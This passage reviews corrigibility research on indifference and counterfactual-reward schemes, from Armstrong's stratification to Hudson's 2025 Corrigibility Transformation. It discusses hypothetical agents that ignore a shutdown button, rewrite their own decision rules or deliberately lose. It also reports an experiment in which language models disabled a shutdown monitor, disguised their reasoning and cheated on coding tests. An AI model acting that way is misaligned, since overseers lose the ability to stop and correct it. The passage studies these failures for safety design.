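The commenter also pointed out that the proposed test guards only against the agent's own influence on people, and the same is true of stratification. If a burglar is going to swap the paper whatever the agent does, the agent would have read the burglar's version under ∅, so that version becomes the goal.

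### The shutdown button

I think Taylor's objection is the most damaging for anyone who wants to use the scheme for corrigibility. Let v be the goal of shutting down, which the humans choose by pressing a button. She first asked whether the humans would ever press it if the agent did nothing. If they wouldn't, the probability of v under ∅ is close to zero, and the formula gives almost no weight to shutting down.

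Taylor then supposed that some people are impatient and will shut down an AI that does nothing, while patient people won't. The agent then aims to find out which kind of people it has and to shut down if they are impatient. It uses what they do after it acts only as evidence of their patience, so in some cases it will ignore the button. Taylor asked Armstrong whether this matched his understanding, and he said it did.

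For example, suppose that 10 per cent of overseers are impatient and always press the button. The other 90 per cent never press it while the agent is idle, but once the agent starts to act, what they see makes them press it half the time. The agent acts, and somebody presses the button. The probability that this overseer is impatient is now

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.18.

So there is an 82 per cent chance that the overseer would have left an idle agent alone. If carrying on is worth 1 under u and 0 under v, and shutting down is worth the reverse, then carrying on scores 0.82 and shutting down scores 0.18, so the agent carries on. It would shut down only if shutting down under v were worth more than 4.5 times as much as carrying on under u.

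The effect gets worse as the agent behaves worse. If its actions are so alarming that every patient overseer presses the button, a press leaves the chance of impatience at 10 per cent. If the agent is so well behaved that patient overseers press only 1 per cent of the time, a press raises the chance of impatience to about 92 per cent, and the agent obeys. With these stakes, it obeys only if patient overseers press less than one time in nine. If it has already found out that its overseers are patient, perhaps by reading their correspondence, it ignores the button.

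People want a shutdown button mainly for cases where an AI does something unexpected, and in those cases this agent discounts the button. The scheme removes the agent's motive to manipulate the button by making its goal independent of what its actions lead people to do, including their attempts to stop it, which a corrigible agent is supposed to tolerate.

### Keeping the choice and keeping the rule

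The agent has an incentive to learn what the humans would have chosen, but no particular incentive to preserve their means of choosing. In the paper example, it could read the paper, burn it, pursue the goal written on it and still score 5.2. It would protect the paper only while it needed the information.

Armstrong describes the agent as indifferent to the actual probability that the humans choose u, provided it can control what its future self does. He needs that condition in the lottery example, where the manipulation scores less than doing nothing only because the later agent obeys the humans' actual choice. If the agent could still find out what the humans would have chosen under ∅, and could make its later self spend the winnings on that, the manipulation would score the same as doing nothing.

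This makes the agent reflectively unstable, meaning that it would change its own decision rule if it could. Before the choice, it scores everything by what the humans would have chosen under ∅, but afterwards it is supposed to pursue what they actually chose. Whenever the two might differ, it gains by rewriting itself beforehand to ignore the actual choice. If it succeeded, it would become the agent in Taylor's objection, which treats the button only as evidence.

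Armstrong notes that compensatory rewards could make the agent stable, since it would have no reason to prevent the switch of goals. He gives no formula for these rewards, and anyone who added one would have to check that it didn't bring back the lottery manipulation.

### Choosing the default

All the scores depend on ∅, so one would like to do without it. A commenter on *Simplified explanation of stratification* suggested a neater foundation. Let the agent hold probabilities for W₀, the goal now on the paper, and choose the strategy s that maximises

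P(W₀ = u) · E[u | W₀ = u, s] + P(W₀ = v) · E[v | W₀ = v, s].

This is an ordinary expected utility calculation that assumes the agent can't change W₀, and it doesn't include ∅. It also scores whole strategies instead of single actions, which Armstrong agreed was an improvement. Reading the paper, for instance, is worth something only as part of a plan to act on what the agent learns from it.

He didn't agree that ∅ could be removed from the definition. The formula works only if somebody knows in advance that W₀ is the node that matters, and in the paper example that is true only because W₀ determines the final goal when the agent does nothing. A different node determines the goal if the humans are going to change their minds, and neither node does if the agent overwrites the paper. With ∅ in the definition, the agent can work out which facts the choice depends on.

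The commenter had also offered a formula that brings ∅ back by weighting the goals according to what would be written on the paper under ∅. Taken literally, though, the formula then averages u over the worlds where u is written on the paper after the agent has carried out its strategy. This is the evidential counterfactual again, and it would give the manipulation a score of 0.75 in Armstrong's lottery.

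Armstrong generally thought of ∅ as "turn yourself off and do nothing". The commenter wondered what practical problems would arise from defining it as producing no output, and suggested that people might instead collect data to identify which causes of their choice they want to preserve. An agent may also reason badly about the consequences of an action it can predict it won't take. For that case, Armstrong suggested that ∅ could be some outside event that would have prevented anyone from turning the AI on.

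In a short follow-up, *Stratified learning and action*, Armstrong realised that ∅ could be a policy of obsessively learning human values instead of inaction. The agent would then act on the values it would have learned if it had done nothing but study them, without having to do the studying. He thought this would remove the tension between learning values and acting on them. But the agent would have to predict the results of an investigation it never carries out.

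An obsessive learner might also do terrible things. Armstrong's example is a default policy, ∅, of taking people apart to see what they prefer. He answers that the agent never has to carry out ∅. If taking people apart would clearly reveal that they object to it, the agent will leave them intact and try to deduce what it would have found. This works if ∅ would harm people but reveal their preferences accurately, but not if ∅ would change those preferences. If ∅ would have pressured people into wanting v, the agent will pursue v even though nobody has pressured them and they want u.

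## 2017 to 2026: the idea is renamed and taken into work on counterfactual rewards

By 2017 Armstrong was treating manipulation as a fault in how an agent learns its goal. In *The best value indifference method (so far)*, he considers an agent that gives each candidate goal a probability, revises the probabilities as it observes people, and pursues the resulting mixture of goals. An action is unbiased if it leaves those probabilities unchanged on average. Asking people an honest question is unbiased because the agent can't tell in advance which way the answer will shift the probabilities, but talking them into a particular goal is biased because it predictably makes that goal more probable.

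Armstrong's remedy is to subtract the bias. Suppose the agent gives u a probability of 0.5, and some action will either raise this to 0.9 or leave it at 0.5, with equal chances. The average afterwards is 0.7, so the bias is 0.2, and the agent treats the two results as 0.7 and 0.3. The results are still 0.4 apart, so the agent still learns something, but the average stays at 0.5. If subtracting would push a probability below 0 or above 1, Armstrong uses the nearest allowed probabilities that have the original average.

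The agent's bets are accurate, unlike those of an agent built on the causal counterfactual. Armstrong's claim that it doesn't have the problem with lotteries is nearly right, but the agent can still gain from manipulation. In his own 2016 lottery, making the humans choose u only if the ticket wins would move the probability of u to 1 after a win and 0 after a loss. The correction leaves the probability after a win at 1 but raises the probability after a loss to about 0.44. A win is then worth 1 and a loss about 0.56 × 0.5 = 0.28, so the plan is worth 0.35, against 0.325 for doing nothing. Neither goal becomes more likely overall, but the plan gains because more of v's probability now falls in the worlds where the ticket loses, and v is worth more than u there.

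The correction also leaves the agent with a goal that nobody chose. After a loss, the agent still gives u almost half the weight, even though the humans have clearly picked v. Armstrong accepted this but argued that the agent would usually avoid biased actions, because it tends to score higher when people agree with it. For the remaining problem, which he called influence, he pointed to a counterfactual method that he said he had earlier called stratification.

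### Tossing a coin to settle the goal

Armstrong's example of influence is a robot that will end up either tidying or cooking. A human will decide later, and both answers are equally likely. The robot could instead toss a fair coin now and adopt whichever goal comes up. This is unbiased, because each goal keeps its probability of 0.5. If starting now produces 10 units of whatever the robot is aiming for and waiting for the human produces only 8, the robot tosses the coin, and half the time it does the job the human would not have chosen.

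A learning process is uninfluenceable if its result depends only on facts that the agent can't affect. In June 2017 Armstrong showed how to build one from any learning process, including a biased one. The agent works out what it would have learned about its goal under a default policy, and treats its observations only as evidence about that. If the default is to wait, the coin toss carries no information about what the human would have said. The robot is still at 0.5 after the toss and has gained nothing. Armstrong described these agents as equivalent to his earlier stratified agents.

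They also share the old difficulty that data can't always settle a counterfactual. The robot can wait or toss the coin, but not both, so it can't learn from data whether the coin would have matched the human's answer. If its model contains a hidden fact that makes the two match, heads counts as finding out what the human wants, and the robot again has an incentive to toss the coin.

### The policy counterfactual

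Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, which they revised in 2018, gave the approach the name "policy counterfactual" and a compact definition. Let X be the event that the humans choose u, π₀ the default policy, s the state in which the world started, and h everything the agent has seen and done so far. Then

I_Y(h) = Σ_s P(s | h) · P(X | s, π₀)

is the probability that X would have happened if the agent had always followed π₀. Y is the name of that hypothetical event. The agent's reward is

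I_Y · u + (1 − I_Y) · v.

The agent can't push I_Y up or down on average. The second factor in the sum uses π₀, so it is fixed for each starting state, whatever the agent actually does. The first factor changes only as the agent learns about the starting state, and the agent can't expect evidence to move its beliefs in a particular direction. Suppose two starting states are equally likely, and the humans would choose u with probability 0.9 in one and 0.3 in the other. I_Y starts at 0.6. A test that reveals the state moves I_Y to 0.9 or 0.3 with equal probability, so the average is still 0.6.

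The paper's running example is a robot at a concert venue. It hands out wristbands that mark customers as 18 or over, and later serves drinks at the bar. Half the customers are adults, and a customer's appearance indicates their age correctly two times in three. The robot loses 1 if it asks for ID, and 1 if the staff, who check one customer in a hundred, catch it making a mistake. It earns 1 for serving a customer with a wristband and loses 1 for serving one without. Giving wristbands only to people who look adult earns about 0.50 per customer. The robot gives them to everyone, because that earns 0.99.

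To correct this, Armstrong and O'Rourke let π₀ be the policy of checking everybody's ID. Under π₀, adults would get wristbands and teenagers wouldn't, so I_Y is the probability that the customer is an adult. Serving everyone now gets an average reward of zero, and the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. The robot never has to follow π₀ itself, which would score −1.

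They compare this with two other ways of making a reward depend on an event.

| Method | What determines which goal counts | What the designers need | Does the actual event control the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compound reward | Whether X happens | An X that the agent can't bias | Yes |
| Policy counterfactual | Whether X would have happened under π₀ | A suitable π₀ | No |
| Causal counterfactual | Rare outside events that the agent can't tell apart from X and its absence | Such events | Yes |

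In the venue, the staff's occasional ID checks can serve as the rare events, and the robot then behaves as it does under the policy counterfactual. The methods differ in the last column. Armstrong and O'Rourke write that the policy counterfactual isn't useful if humans are meant to control the agent through X in the actual world. For example, if a manager put a wristband on a customer as an order to serve them, the robot would treat it as a clue to the customer's age. Taylor had made the same point about the shutdown button in 2016. For control in the actual world, Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend the causal counterfactual. Taylor had also described the bad bets an agent makes under that method.

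### What the 2020 paper proves

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows that every uninfluenceable process is unbiased (the paper's word is "unriggable"). It also proves a weaker converse. If the model may contain enough possible environments, then for any unbiased process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same average goal after every history, and therefore the same best behaviour.

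The matching process can have strange goals. In the paper's main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. If all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely, each career is equally likely whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unbiased. The child can still influence it, because when the parents disagree, the choice of whom to ask determines the answer. The matching uninfluenceable process has to use goals that neither parent proposed. For example, when both would say banker, the goal is 1.5 times the banker's reward minus 0.5 times the doctor's.

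In a more worrying chess example, a coin decides whether the agent plays white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the two goals but not the colours, so that it would want its opponent to win. The swap is unbiased because each goal keeps its even chance, and the agent makes it because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Since the theorem preserves the optimal behaviour, some formally uninfluenceable process would also have the agent lose on purpose. Uninfluenceability stops an agent from affecting its goal, but whether anybody intended that goal depends on how the designers set up the process, which in the counterfactual version means the choice of π₀.

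Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is biased exactly when some relabelling of its goals would lead the agent to accept a result certain to be worse by every one of those goals. Suppose the mother is sure to say banker, which is worth 10 points, the father is sure to say doctor, which is worth 1, and asking the mother loses 1 point under either goal. The child still asks her, because that earns 9 points rather than 1.

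They also trained simple agents in a small grid, with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south, and a parent on either side. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk to the mother, so the right goal is defined as whatever she would say.

| Parents' answers | What the ordinary learner does | Its true score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
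| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Walks to the mother to hear her say it, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Avoids both parents and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

The scoring rule guarantees that the counterfactual agent does well here, so the ordinary learner's mistakes are more informative. In the second row, the ordinary learner stays away because it can predict exactly what it would hear.

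The paper ends with a limitation that is important for corrigibility. A learning process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be biased, so designers who want an unbiased one must settle a lot in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

### Later work on corrigibility

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes the closest descendant, a method it presents as a generalisation of the 2020 paper, among others. The method marks part of the world as "delicate", such as the political beliefs of a recommendation system's users. The agent then scores each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under a default action. This gives the agent no incentive to change users' beliefs, though it may still change them by accident.

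Armstrong's second version uses the default only to decide which goal counts. It predicts an action's consequences realistically, including people's reactions. The path-specific agent also uses the default to predict those reactions. If beliefs are delicate, it plans as though its behaviour won't change anyone's mind, so its forecasts can be wrong. Farquhar and colleagues add that experiments generally can't measure the effects designers need beyond a single time step, so designers have to rely on a causal model.

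Farquhar and colleagues don't discuss stratified indifference by name, and neither do Carey and Everitt, Thornley or Hudson, whose later proposals appear below. The name has mostly disappeared, and so have the strata.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) instead uses the goal people have actually entered as the baseline, so they keep the control they lose under the policy counterfactual. The agent receives its goal through an input terminal and makes each plan as if the signal there will never change. It therefore has no direct reason to spend resources on influencing the signal.

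In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) set out three requirements beyond indifference. An agent must shut down whenever people tell it to, make sure they are in a position to give that instruction when carrying on would be worse than stopping, and keep shutdown itself from doing harm. Unlike compensatory rewards, Taylor's causal version gives an agent a reason to keep its shutdown equipment working and to avoid building helpers that won't stop. It doesn't give the agent a reason to keep people properly informed.

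Carey and Everitt don't analyse the policy counterfactual, but it would fail their first requirement, because the agent treats an instruction as evidence about what people would have wanted. Their own algorithm drops indifference and imposes the three requirements as constraints. Two of these refer to the human's true utility function, and Carey and Everitt acknowledge that anyone who had that function could simply build an agent to maximise it.

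A proof posted on LessWrong in 2023 shows that no agent can be indifferent to an event in one natural sense and also always bet sensibly. In its example, Northland and Southland are at war, and an agent can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier will persuade his hosts to surrender, so the country he visits has only a 0.1 probability of winning. He charges a small fee for carrying a bet against his hosts.

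| Courier goes to | Bet on | Profit if Northland wins | Profit if Southland wins | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

Sensible betting means that if two actions make a Northland victory equally likely, the agent takes the one with the higher average. So it prefers the second row to the first and the fourth to the third. Indifference to the war means that if one action yields more whoever wins, the agent takes that one. So it prefers the third row to the second, by 0.1 either way, and the first to the fourth, which makes its preferences circular.

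Stratified indifference avoids the circle by giving up this kind of indifference. The agent has only one goal here, profit, so u and v are the same and Armstrong's formula reduces to ordinary expected utility. The agent therefore chooses 0.8 over 0.1, even if that tips the war. The formula removes only the gain from changing which goal counts.

One commenter thought the sensible betting condition should be dropped. An AI could raise human intelligence through careful studies or with a virus that also makes everybody love the AI. Nobody presses the shutdown button in either case, and the virus works sooner, so the betting condition favours the virus. Armstrong's formula would also favour it if people would have left an idle AI running, because only u would then count.

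Thornley's 2025 proposal also aims to ensure that an agent gains nothing by changing its chance of being shut down. Instead of adjusting the agent's utilities, it leaves gaps in the agent's preferences. Designers train the agent to have preferences only between "trajectories", or possible lives, of the same length, and to choose at random between lives of different lengths. Thornley calls this POST. His example is an agent that makes paperclips and can allow or resist shutdown.

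- If it allows shutdown, it stops early with 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) or late with 3 (probability 0.1), an average of 1.2.
- If it resists, at a cost of 1 paperclip, it stops early with 0 (probability 0.1) or late with 2 (probability 0.9), an average of 1.8.

An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares outcomes with early shutdown only with each other, and does the same for outcomes with late shutdown. It finds that allowing shutdown is better in both comparisons, so it allows it. Thornley derives this from POST and some further conditions that he expects competent agents to meet.

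But the comparison conditions on how long the agent lasts, and conditioning made the lottery manipulation possible. Thornley considers a case in which surviving after resisting shutdown is a sign that the agent is powerful and can make 10 paperclips. Resisting is then worse if the agent stops early and better if it stops late, so the rule no longer forbids it. He expects such cases to cause little trouble in practice, partly because surviving after allowing shutdown would also be a good sign, since it would suggest that people are happy to let the agent continue.

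*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no agent maximising a single stream of reward can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' criteria in every environment of a class where it can switch itself off or rewire its reward to a very high constant. The paper therefore replaces the single utility function with several separate rewards in strict order, with safety ahead of the task, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh a breach of safety.

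In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem carry a high "safety tax", meaning that they make the agent worse at its job. He also thinks the case for needing them is incomplete, because an agent that cares about human welfare, among other things, might have good reason to accept shutdown when carrying on would be catastrophic.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson 2025) describes a method that converts almost any goal into a corrigible one and is meant to avoid the tax. Hudson presented the method at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

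1. Give the agent an option, with every action, to reject any change of goal at no cost.
2. Reward each action with the value it would be predicted to have under the original goal if the agent rejected all changes.
3. Add a small bonus if the agent in fact accepts changes.
4. Pay the reward as soon as the agent has chosen, and have it care about nothing later.

Suppose an agent is heading for a target and may receive a shutdown request on the way. The direct route is worth 10 if it rejects requests and 5 if it accepts them. A detour to disable the signal is worth 8 either way. With its original goal, the agent takes the direct route and rejects requests. If its makers forbid it to reject them, it takes the detour. After the transformation, the direct route is worth 10 and the detour 8 whether or not the agent accepts requests. The bonus makes accepting the better choice, so the agent takes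 the direct route and stops when asked.

Hudson keeps the central idea of the early indifference schemes, which is to value actions as though the change of goal won't happen. But the method replaces the compensatory reward with a prediction and needs no default action. The lottery manipulation also seems to fail. In Fallenstein's version of it, an agent that rejects every command carries on whether or not the ticket wins, so buying the ticket and the device is worth only its true 8.1, and the agent keeps its 10. The biggest difference from stratified indifference is that the goal does change when a real command arrives.

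Hudson proves that an agent with the new goal performs as well as one with the original goal until somebody requests a change, provided that other people and systems respond to what the agent does and not to which goal it has. The guarantee does not prevent an agent from blocking changes when doing so has no downside for the agent, from blocking them as a side effect of something else, or from doing a lot of damage before anyone steps in.

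In one experiment, Hudson gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning showed that they intended to cheat. When the models could switch the monitor off, they did so 73 per cent of the time, but only 1 per cent of the time when instructed to follow the transformed goal. Those instructions also reduced attempts to disguise their reasoning from about 17 per cent to almost none. Hudson used only a prompt to give the instructions, and expects training to work more robustly. The models still cheated in 92 per cent of cases, because the transformation doesn't change what the original goal rewards.
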